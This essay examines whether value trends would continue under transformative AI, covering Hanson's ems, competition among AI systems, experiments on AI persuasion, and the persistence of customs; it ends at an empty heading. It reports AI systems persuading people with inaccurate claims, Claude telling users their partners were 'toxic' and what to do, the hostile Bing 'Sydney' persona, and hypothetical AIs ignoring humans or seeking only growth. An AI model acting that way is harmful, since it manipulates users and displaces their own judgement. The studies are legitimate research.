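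The comparison with farmers has a weakness, because Hanson's ems, though poor, would live in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger, pain or disease. If farmers were conservative because they feared famine and plague, ems might have less reason to be. But ems would exist only as long as someone paid for their hardware, so they could not take survival for granted. Hanson thinks many could retire by running very slowly, since a slower mind costs less. The security of that retirement might affect their values more than their wages did.

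The choice of whom to copy could matter more than either. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs. If those people were devout, a devout majority could appear within months without anyone becoming more religious.

The forecast also depends on ems having human minds. The AI systems now advancing fastest are trained programs rather than copies of brains. They didn't evolve in forager bands, so there is no particular reason to expect them to become more conservative as their incomes fall. Competition among them could still favour some values over others, but not necessarily those of farmers.

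### Drifting values

More recently, Hanson has argued that values are already changing with too little competition to keep them useful. In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), he says that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease soon destroyed those that adopted harmful customs. In his account, nations have since absorbed these cultures, and a single global elite now sets the norms for most nations. He adds that wealth and peace let cultures survive their mistakes, while activists keep changing the norms.

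Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. Some of it is random and some is the return to forager habits. His strongest evidence is low birth rates, because a culture whose members have too few children shrinks unless it recruits outsiders. His other examples, such as excessive spending on education and medicine, depend much more on his judgement of what counts as excessive.

The growing gaps between national averages also fit badly with the idea of a single world culture, unless only the elites have converged.

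If values are drifting at random, forecasters can't extrapolate the trends, with or without AI. But Hanson's own test found that most recent changes went in the same direction. Random drift is therefore a better reason to doubt forecasts for the next few centuries than for the next few decades.

He expects birth rates to decide the matter eventually. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in about 260 years. This assumes that nearly all the children stay and have large families themselves, which becomes harder to believe as a group grows.

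AI might restore competition sooner. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes people will let markets govern AI systems more freely than they let markets govern human life, and that this will select for cultures that work. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AI systems too much and giving them the protections humans have, or by hating them too much. Even if he is right, competition would improve the AI systems' cultures first.

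### Whether competition produces familiar values

A common fear is that competing AI systems would lose every value except the drive to gain resources and multiply. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, replies that human values came from the same kind of competition. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Affection helps people cooperate, and anger and envy help them punish cheats and stop anyone from becoming too powerful.

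Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet many different species survive. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others evolve to counter it.

He thinks cooperative values need certain conditions, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between parties who remember each other. The last of these is easy to show with an example. Suppose two traders each gain 3 whenever both deal honestly. A trader who cheats gains 5 once, but after that neither trusts the other and each gains only 1 per deal. If *p* is the chance of another deal after each one, then on average

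- always dealing honestly brings 3 ÷ (1 − *p*)
- cheating the first time brings 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Honesty is worthwhile as long as *p* is at least 0.5. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan that is legally responsible for its members. The clan would then have a reputation to protect, which would discourage cheating even by ems that existed for only a few hours and rarely met anyone twice.

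Millidge accepts that AI systems might not meet his conditions. A system much stronger than all the others together wouldn't need partners. Systems that could read each other's thoughts might cooperate so reliably that anger at cheats would serve no purpose. A system with enough computing power might not need a rule against stealing, because it could work out each time whether stealing would benefit it.

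Commenters on Millidge's talk also objected that AI systems could be loyal and fair to each other while ignoring humans, much as humans cooperate with each other and treat other species badly. This is a serious problem for the hope that competition will produce moral universalism, because if cooperation depends on roughly equal power, it gives the strong no reason to care about the weak.

Even if Millidge is right, his argument doesn't show that the value trends would continue. Farmers also felt affection, curiosity and envy, yet many approved of slavery. Values could remain recognisably human and still become much less tolerant. Millidge's best evidence on this point is that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But they did so when armies and factories needed large numbers of people, so their success is weak evidence about competition between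 machines.

### Whether limits on competition would work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less optimistic than Millidge in a July 2025 talk (*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). He separates two problems that people often confuse.

The first is a race that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. All sides would gain by agreeing to stop and enforcing the agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem, partly because better technology may make it easier to check that promises are kept.

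The second problem arises when some values give their holders a competitive advantage. Carlsmith doubts that an AI system with good values could always do whatever its rivals do to gain resources and then spend them on better things. It might refuse to lie, or might have to protect fragile humans whom its rivals could ignore. His extreme example is a "locust", which values only growth and consumption, so nobody can offer it a deal to grow more slowly.

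A fall to subsistence could involve either problem. If ems made copies mainly to avoid losing business to rivals, most would be better off if they all agreed to make fewer. If some wanted as many copies of themselves as possible, others would have to restrain them by force.

Hanson thinks such limits would have to cover the whole world, because partial limits favour whoever evades them. If 99% of minds stopped copying themselves and the other 1% kept doubling every month, the 1% would outnumber the rest in less than seven months. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require limits on locust-like values, but he worries that a government strong enough to impose them could become tyrannical or stop all progress.

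The spread of farming gives some support to the fear that competition can spread bad arrangements. Farmers were sicker than foragers and did harder, duller work, yet farming replaced foraging almost everywhere, partly because farmers were more numerous and better at war. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) describes a talk in which the speaker made a more general argument that even harmless-looking technologies can lower well-being if they give an advantage to institutions that make people worse off. Schaeffer couldn't decide whether the talk was obvious or wrong.

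Ownership rules could limit copying without banning it. For example, a law could require anyone who makes a new mind to give it assets paying $10,000 a year. In the earlier example, if the world began with 10 billion people, output would reach $100,000 trillion a year. That could support at most 10 trillion minds at $10,000 each, so the population could grow a thousandfold instead of ten-thousandfold, and average income would not fall. The law would still have Hanson's problem, since minds made secretly or abroad would be cheaper.

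### Human values and the values of the average mind

Even if average income across all minds returned to subsistence, humans might be a tiny minority of those minds and need not be poor themselves. Hanson expects the arrival of ems to make many humans rich, even though the ems would be poor. Ems would do nearly all the work, while most humans would live far from em cities, comfortably retired on their investments.

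In the same example, the world would have 100 trillion minds, of which 10 billion were still human. Humans' earnings would depend on their share of total income.

| Humans' share of all income | Income per human | Income per digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | about $950 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | about $1,000 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | about $1,000 |

Humans could lose 99.9% of the economy and be no poorer on average than before, though someone who owned nothing could still be destitute.

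Hanson's theory then predicts opposite changes in the two populations. Humans with secure investments would have even less reason to obey farmers' rules and should keep becoming more tolerant and less religious, while ems should become more conservative. The invented index used earlier starts at 0.40 for an income of $10,000 and rises by 0.19 for each tenfold rise in income. If humans and digital minds both respond to income as people do today, the index in the first row of the table would rise to 0.73 for humans and fall to 0.20 for digital minds.

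The forecast for humans depends mainly on whether their property rights last. Hanson thinks they might, because ems would rely on the same laws to protect their property from each other. Carlsmith distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. A parent who hires a guard still decides whom the guard protects. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work while serving human purposes. But unlike the guard, they could be thousands of times stronger and faster than the people they serve, and humans who supplied neither work nor soldiers would have little to bargain with if the law changed.

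It is harder to say how much the two populations would affect each other. Ems might govern the cities, make most of the films and write most of the laws, so a conservative em majority could influence humans rich enough to ignore economic pressure. Anyone measuring "the world's values" would also have to decide whom to interview. If a future World Values Survey drew its usual 1,200 respondents at random from all the minds in the example, it would have about an 11% chance of including any humans.

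## AI as a direct influence on what people value

Hanson's digital minds might one day influence humans by governing cities and making films. AI systems already influence people by talking to them. If that influence became strong enough, it could outweigh the material drivers.

There is more evidence that AI can change people's values through conversation than in any other way. AI could also change values by producing much of the culture that people and later AI systems learn from, or by making it easy to alter brains and genes, but the support for both of these is mostly argument.

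### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in three experiments on British policy questions. The 4,055 participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

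| Persuader | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win £1,000. AI beat them largely by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

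Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier British experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

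Even the 1.9-point change that lasted after one short chat is about as large as a year and a half of change in Canadian views on homosexuality, whose rated justifiability rose by about 25 points out of 100 between 2000 and 2020, or 1.25 points a year. This comparison overstates AI's influence if, as is probable, people hold their views on policy less firmly than their views on homosexuality. But people can talk to AI every day, and if the lasting effects added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects add up, which matters more for a long-term forecast than the size of any single effect.

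### From opinions to values

Someone can change her mind about a policy without changing what she values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure changes in values themselves. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

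The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Neutral conversations with another chatbot made no difference.

The title overstates what the experiment can show. Participants rated the same acts each time, so the results don't show whether someone who became more lenient about one manager also became more tolerant of favouritism in general. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their neutral conversations alone could not rule it out, because they mixed high and low starting ratings, whose drifts would cancel out.

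*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a standard questionnaire about broad values. Its 200 American participants read three real dilemmas in turn and wrote advice on each. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI instead.

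People who had talked to a model then gave 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight to personal interests, especially success and status, than the readers did. The shift was in nearly the same direction for all three models. Participants' stated concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups had disappeared. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the result.

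Spoken conversation can have a similar effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants gave their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). A voice assistant that was not told to persuade them moved their opinions by 0.37 points. Assistants that were told to persuade them moved their opinions by 0.96 points in one direction and 0.38 in the other.

An assistant can therefore push many people the same way even if its developer wants it to be neutral. A push that fades within the hour would matter little if people rarely used AI, but it could matter a good deal if they consulted AI before most decisions, because they would make those decisions before the effect faded.

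### Which values language models express

Today's models mostly lean towards the secular, self-expressive side of the survey measures, at least in English. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday requests. For someone grieving, a traditional reply might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

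People's choices varied widely within every country, with the average close to the middle. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores fell within the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional replies. Another model classified the replies, with 80% to 91% accuracy on examples with known answers.

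The models' values overlap with the secular, tolerant side of values surveys but don't match any actual population, so calling them Western liberals would be too simple. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models agreed on about half of the positions in a broad questionnaire. They described people as equal, which fits the emancipative side, but they also endorsed a highest state of consciousness that transcends the ego, which few secular Europeans would mention. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on ten dimensions. Most models differed more from the nearest country than any two countries differed from each other.

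Models may also influence people through their descriptions of what other people value. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries further towards self-expression values than the surveys did, by roughly 10% to 30% of a typical country's distance from the centre of the map. Someone who asked one of these models what people in her country believe could get a slightly too liberal answer. Inglehart thought that acceptance of gay people sped up once it looked like the majority view, so this error might help liberal norms spread. The effect would probably be small, and three of the models erred slightly in the traditional direction on the religious axis.

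### What happens in ordinary use

Experiments show how AI can affect people who have agreed to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude instead. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A third, Duvenaud, argues that people stay free because governments need them.

Researchers used an automated tool to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a housing project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead them about which animals live there. It could also pressure them into the view that economic needs come first, without misleading them about the facts, or write them a public comment that they don't agree with.

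Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 of them daily. They were more common when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. In some, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

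Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Developers use such ratings in training, so they could end up rewarding a model for doing people's moral thinking for them. The problem also seemed to grow in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of users leaving ratings may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm in individual conversations, so their results can't show whether anyone's values changed permanently. They did find that some people already hand over to AI the judgements through which their values would normally affect their lives.

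### When models learn from the people they influence

AI models may learn from users whom earlier models influenced. Suppose a model learns from some users the view that a certain custom is unfair, and repeats it to others. They treat this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model learns from their greater confidence and repeats the view more firmly, although nobody has found a new reason to believe it.

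Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when this process runs away. In their mathematical model, one AI system and its users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. The group settles on a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of users, *λ*₁ is the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ is the weight each user gives to the system's belief. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, and the group goes wrong. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth.

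The condition looks very easy to meet with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. The users in the model also never talk to each other, and the question they consider has a correct answer, which many questions about values may not have. For values, the more relevant prediction is that people's views would become more alike.

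In one simulation, a language model played 100 people consulting an adviser who could see all their views. On each of four topics, the group's views ended up close to one extreme. Real people may be harder to sway than simulated ones.

Qiu and colleagues also examined 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could study. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

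The researchers call this early-stage evidence, which is fair because other things may have changed around the same dates, and people may ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without believing fewer things. The study shows that a feedback loop is possible and detectable, but not that AI has already made people's values more uniform.

### Culture that depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) extends its argument about lost influence from governments to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to learn them and pass them on. As Hanson also argues, the most harmful customs tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. Many cruel customs still lasted for centuries, but this weak protection set some limit on how harmful a culture could become.

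AI could loosen that limit. If AI systems wrote most stories, chose who saw them and discussed them with each other, an idea could spread because machines could easily produce and repeat it, whether or not it helped anyone. Nobody would have to impose this. People might choose AI culture because it was cheap and made to fit their tastes, just as some already choose AI companions for their patience.

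The best early example of an AI's behaviour influencing later models is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so it entered the text used to train later models. Some models from other companies later imitated it after a few lines of prompting. *Social Priors* (2026) describes how published accounts of people using AI could similarly affect how much later models trust and cooperate with their users. Both examples concern the behaviour of AI systems, and neither shows a change in human values.

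Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest for a future in which AI systems are much of the audience as well as the authors. As long as people choose what to watch and read, a story that bores or disgusts them will not spread widely. Sharma and colleagues suggest that problems could start earlier, if people working with AI outcompeted people working without it and produced work that expressed the AI system's values more than their own.

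On this argument, values would drift rather than return to older ones, since the ideas that machines spread easily could be tolerant or intolerant. But the spread of ideas by machines would weaken the link Welzel's theory depends on, because people would no longer adopt mainly the values that were useful in their own lives.

### Changing brains and genes

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, worries about what happens if AI does exactly what people want. Medicine could then give people far more control over their desires. Ozempic already reduces appetite, and Dearnaley imagines similar drugs that could strengthen or weaken any human drive. He also considers brain implants, genetic engineering, and persuasion by AI systems far more capable than today's.

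An AI system that served people's wants while also changing them would have no fixed target. Dearnaley compares it to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weathervane on its bonnet points, even though the car's own movement turns the vane. For example, people might ask for a drug that removes jealousy. Without jealousy, they might see less point in marriage and raise their children differently, and those children might ask for changes their grandparents would have hated. Each generation could approve of the next step, yet the final values might have almost nothing in common with the original ones. Dearnaley's personal guess is that the risk is roughly 50%.

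Two people who replied to Dearnaley thought a highly capable AI system would prevent this. One argued that it would understand how unsettled human wants are and wouldn't simply obey the latest ones. The other argued that new facts should change only how people pursue their deepest aims, so the system should protect those aims from the start. Dearnaley answered that most people can't say which of their values are deepest, and asked why an AI system serving a later society should defer to an earlier one. Both replies assume that developers would build a system that sometimes overrules people for the sake of their former values, which many people would not want either.

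All this is conjecture, since wanting less food is very different from wanting a different society. Genetic change would also be slow. If parents edited the genes of one baby in ten from now on, only about 5% of adults aged 20 to 80 would have edited genes in fifty years. A popular drug, by contrast, could spread within a few years.

Values could also change in different directions. Dearnaley mentions removing people's tendency to dehumanise outsiders, which would increase moral universalism, but a government might prefer a drug that made people obedient. The first changes would reflect the values of people who had grown up under the old conditions, so material drivers would still influence where the process began, though they might matter very little after that.

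### Why the influence might stay small

Persuasion on its own may never have such large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were paid to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, which few people would do for a political campaign. They also note that limited attention and existing attitudes have always made mass persuasion hard, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. If rival campaigns all used AI, much of their influence might cancel out.

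A government could prevent that by giving every citizen a personal AI persuader that never tires and blocking competing ones. Years of such one-sided persuasion would be very different from anything the experiments tested, and from the older state campaigns that Welzel studied.

Where people have a choice, they may pick the AI they already agree with. A devout family could use an assistant that quotes scripture, and a secular family could avoid it. AI would then mostly confirm people's existing values, and the gaps between groups might last longer because fewer people would hear opposing views. Qiu and colleagues similarly say that personalised models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

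Developers' published principles could also make AI a stabilizing influence on values. Under Anthropic's principles for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces in part, Claude should not by default volunteer personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though it may explain the arguments. Abortion is one of the twelve items in Welzel's index, so a model that follows this rule should not openly campaign for the emancipative answer.

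Yet this kind of neutrality favors some values over others. Sharma and colleagues think assistants should treat values as something each person must discover for themselves. A parent who believes that children should accept their elders' values would not call that neutral. It is close to the belief in free choice that indexes of emancipative values measure. An assistant that helped hundreds of millions of people decide for themselves would probably reinforce the existing trends, even if it never took a side. But companies and governments can rewrite such principles much faster than a society can change its incomes or family structure.

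For the next decade or so, a large change in incomes or security would probably affect values more than conversations with AI would. This is least certain for children. Hackenburg, Teng, Rahman and their colleagues all tested adults, whose basic priorities Inglehart considered largely settled. Nobody has yet measured the values of people who learned to talk, read and argue with the help of an AI system. Parents, schools or governments would often choose that system for them.

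## Whether the values would outlast the conditions that produced them

Most people who are adults when transformative AI arrives will still be alive twenty years later, and they will have formed their values in a world of jobs, rent and human teachers. The argument against extrapolation assumes that values respond to new conditions, but these people's values might change slowly or not at all. They may keep their values out of habit, or because they believe the values are right whatever happens to the economy. Their laws and schools may also pass the same values on to their children.

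### Habit

If Inglehart is right, a population's average values change mainly through cohort replacement. Suppose that everyone lives for *L* years as an adult, and that new adults score *g* points higher than the people who die. After *t* years, the average has moved by

*g* × *t* ÷ *L*

If the gap is 20 points and adult life lasts 60 years, the average moves 5 points in 15 years. If medicine doubled adult life to 120 years, the average would move only 2.5 points in the same period.

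An economy can change much faster than that. In 15 years, income per head grows by about a third at 2% a year, but about fiftyfold at 30% a year. Nobody knows how much AI will speed up growth, but at anything close to the higher rate, most adults would hold values formed in a different kind of economy.

Habit would also hide a break in a trend. Suppose a country's adults are aged 20 to 80, with equal numbers at each age. The oldest score 40 on some measure of tolerance, the youngest score 60, and the average is 50. AI then changes how children grow up, and the table starts when the first of those children reach adulthood.

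| Years later | Old trend continues | New adults score 60, like the youngest before them | New adults score 40, like the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55 | 54.4 | 49.4 |
| 30 | 60 | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

In the middle case, the trend among the young has stopped completely, yet after 15 years the national average is only 0.6 points below the old forecast, a difference too small for a survey of 1,200 people to detect. Even if young adults returned fully to the values of people sixty years older, the average would fall by less than a point in the first 15 years. The break would show much sooner among the youngest adults, because on the old trend they should score 65 after 15 years. Forecasters should therefore compare each new generation with the previous one at the same age, and pay less attention to national averages.

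Another reason Inglehart expects long delays is that he thinks a society's whole history shapes its values, not just how secure its people feel now.

But adults also change their minds, sometimes in large numbers. For cohort replacement to explain all of the 25-point rise in Canadian acceptance of homosexuality between 2000 and 2020, new adults would have had to score 75 points higher on a 100-point scale than the people who died. Many Canadians who were already adults in 2000 must have become more tolerant. Inglehart suggests that this was partly due to conformity, in which case their tolerance could also fall within twenty years if the pressure to conform reversed.

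East Germany is the closest thing to a direct test of how long values outlast the conditions behind them. In 1990, after four decades of communism, its people acquired West Germany's laws, currency and markets almost overnight. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans did, and that the difference was especially large among older people. But the gap was closing, and they calculated that it would disappear within one to two generations.

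This supports the premise that values respond to new conditions after a delay of several decades. The delay might be different after transformative AI, because East Germans had 60 million neighbours who already knew how to live in the new system, while the first generation in an AI economy will have no one to learn from who grew up in one.

### Customs that outlived their causes

Some researchers think that values can last for centuries after their causes have gone. The best-known example is the plough. Women can do much of the work in hoe farming, but ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength. In societies that adopted the plough, men therefore took over the field work and women worked more at home.

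In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether the beliefs that went with this division of labour survived it. They linked records of how pre-industrial ethnic groups farmed to the places where their descendants live now. Descendants of plough users had less egalitarian attitudes to women, and fewer of the women among them had paid jobs or took part in politics. The pattern held between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district. It also held among immigrants' children who had grown up in Europe or the United States, very few of whom are likely to have used a plough.

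Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn used the fact that ploughing benefits some crops, such as wheat and barley, more than others, such as sorghum and millet. Which of these crops grow well in a place depends on soil and climate, not on what people think about women.

Other studies report similar persistence. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found that Africans whose ancestors lost the most people to slave traders trust others less today. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), found that German towns whose people murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were also more violent towards Jews in the 1920s and voted more heavily for the Nazis.

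The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind. Places close to each other tend to be alike, so two unrelated maps can match surprisingly well. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he replaced the historical data in well-known studies with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. The random numbers often fitted present-day outcomes at least as well as the real history did. He also pointed out that the result on slavery and trust is no longer statistically significant without Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. But those countries supply about a quarter of the people surveyed, and it is hard to justify leaving them out.

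Researchers also have little reason to write about a custom that vanished along with its cause, so the literature is biased toward customs that persisted.

Even if the findings are sound, the effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation in the historical condition typically goes with a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations today. Habits could still be strong in the short run. If each generation kept 70% of the difference it inherited, only about a quarter would remain after four generations, or roughly a century.

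The differences these studies find between groups can also persist while all the groups change. Nearly all of Europe farmed with ploughs, yet it now has some of the most equal attitudes to women in the world. A history of ploughing may have slowed the change there, but it clearly didn't prevent the change. But comparisons between groups miss any old influence that affected all of them. Early Christianity shaped the whole of Europe, so a study comparing European towns would find little trace of its influence.

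Families may also pass on labels more reliably than convictions. Twin studies summarised in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* suggest that parents strongly influence which religion their children say they belong to, but have little influence on how religious the children become. Similarly, people raised by liberal parents might still call themselves liberal after AI had changed what they would tolerate. Their answers to questions about particular situations, such as who should get a scarce job, would be better evidence of their values than the label.

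Voigtländer and Voth found that hatred of Jews persisted less in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. That is a reason to expect old customs to fade faster in the future than they did in medieval Germany, especially if people everywhere talk to the same few AI systems.

### Laws, schools and constitutions

Institutions can pass a value on to people who would not have learned it at home. According to the review in IEET, many industrial societies still have laws and institutions that reflect values from the age of farming, and old attitudes to women lingered long after machines had made physical strength less important. Today's values could persist in an AI economy in the same way.

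A law against firing people for being gay, for example, constrains even employers who disapprove of gay people. More gay people can then be open at work, their colleagues get to know them, and children grow up thinking this is normal. Schools can teach equality to children whose parents reject it. Constitutions protect such laws and teaching by making some laws very hard to change. An amendment to the United States constitution needs the support of three-quarters of the states, so thirteen states can block a change that all the others want.

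None of this depends directly on how rich or secure people are. But institutions need people to run them and enforce their rules, and those people have interests. The Fifteenth Amendment, which the United States adopted in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. In the late 1870s, northern politicians lost interest in protecting Black voters in the South. Southern states then kept most Black citizens from voting with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. The text of the amendment never changed, but it had little effect in much of the South until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

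An institution is therefore likely to last if the people who benefit from it can defend it without relying on whatever AI takes away. Women would still be about half of all voters if they lost their jobs, and any party that tried to restrict their rights would risk losing most of their votes. Immigrants and people abroad mostly can't vote where the decisions affecting them are made. Part of their protection comes from employers who want workers, and those employers might stop supporting them if machines did the work. Laws that protect foreigners could fail decades before laws that protect women, even if the public once supported both equally.

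Schools could also fail less visibly. They might stay open with the same timetables and exams while governments changed what they taught. A forecaster who counted years of schooling would miss this change.

### Whether people need their values to be useful

Habits weaken and institutions can lose their defenders, but people might also keep a value because they think it is right. Morris and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard disagree about how much that belief matters.

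In Morris's view, people adjust their values to whatever works. Morris therefore argues that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for all societies are wasting their time, and that people will abandon today's values once those values stop being helpful.

Korsgaard's *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015) replies to him in the same book. She separates "positive values", which a society holds, from "real moral values", which it ought to hold. People take the values they hold to be real moral values. A man who returns a lost wallet thinks that he ought to, and it doesn't occur to him that honesty helps industrial economies grow. Korsgaard's *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010) makes a related argument that biologists who find the beginnings of morality in the kindness of apes pay too little attention to the capacity to do something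 because one thinks one ought to.

Morris rejects the distinction. According to a review of his work, he thinks the only real distinction is between the values that evolution gave all humans, such as fairness, and the forms those values take in a particular society. He describes a research trip to Kenya on which he and his companion were determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants. Once there, they found they couldn't look after themselves and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this as evidence that people come to hold the values their circumstances require.

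Pitetti disagrees. He argues that Morris already depended on the cheap labour of people in poor countries while he lived in England, and merely saw it in Kenya. The story is also weak evidence because it shows only that Morris changed what he did, and someone can hire a servant while still thinking there is something wrong with it.

The two views lead to different forecasts. In an industrial economy, for example, the belief that women have as much right to paid work as men is useful because it gives employers more talent to choose from. If machines did the work, that advantage would disappear.

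- Morris's theory predicts that people would give the belief up once some other arrangement worked better.
- Korsgaard's view predicts that people would go on thinking it wrong to exclude women, because economic output was never their reason. They would change their minds only if they came to believe they had been mistaken.

History is a reason not to rely too much on Korsgaard's view. Medieval farmers also sincerely believed that hierarchy was right, and most of their descendants reject it. People are good at finding reasons for whatever suits them, and each generation has to be convinced again. The reviewer of Morris thinks that argument and education can sustain a society's values for decades, but that over centuries the values that help societies compete will prevail.

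Morris's theory also has a gap, because a value can stop being useful without becoming harmful. Competition removes values that put a society at a disadvantage. If women's right to work made no difference to output, a society that kept believing in it would do as well as one that stopped. Today's values would be in more danger if holding them required sacrifices, for instance if caring about strangers meant sharing a fixed income with them.

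Ranalli accuses Morris of confusing the question of which society is likely to win with the question of which society people would want to live in. Rome lasted for centuries, but its slaves had little reason to want to live there. Ranalli also thinks that values have helped cause economic change, and that the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment brought industrial society closer. If so, people's beliefs could influence what kind of AI economy they build, instead of merely adapting to it.

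The history of slavery offers some evidence for both sides. Morris argues that forced labour declined because factories paid enough to attract free workers, and because manufacturers resented competitors who still used slaves. A commenter on the review of Morris objected that religious campaigners had begun to organise in Britain by the late eighteenth century. Within about fifty years, Britain went from being a leading slave-trading country to committing a great deal of money and naval power to hunting slave traders. The patrols may have hindered foreign competitors, but that seems a poor explanation for why so many ordinary people signed petitions.

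The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and argues that societies have become more liberal because people have gradually discovered moral truths. If he is right, a change in the economy would be no reason to expect people to forget them. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) quotes Hanson's reply that liberal values are more common in richer countries, and that a country whose wealth jumps unusually fast also sees an unusual jump in these values. The comparison between rich and poor countries is well supported, but the claim about jumps fits badly with China's boom and with most studies that follow the same places over time.

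Some values may be easier to keep than others because of the reasons people give for them. Someone who supports immigration because hospitals need nurses will lose that reason if machines can do the nursing. Someone who supports girls' education because the economy needs engineers will lose that reason if machines can do the engineering. The usual argument for tolerating homosexuality, that it harms nobody, doesn't depend on the economy, so AI wouldn't weaken it. Researchers rarely ask people why they hold their values, but the answers would help forecasters more than another decade of data on average survey responses.

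### Lock-in

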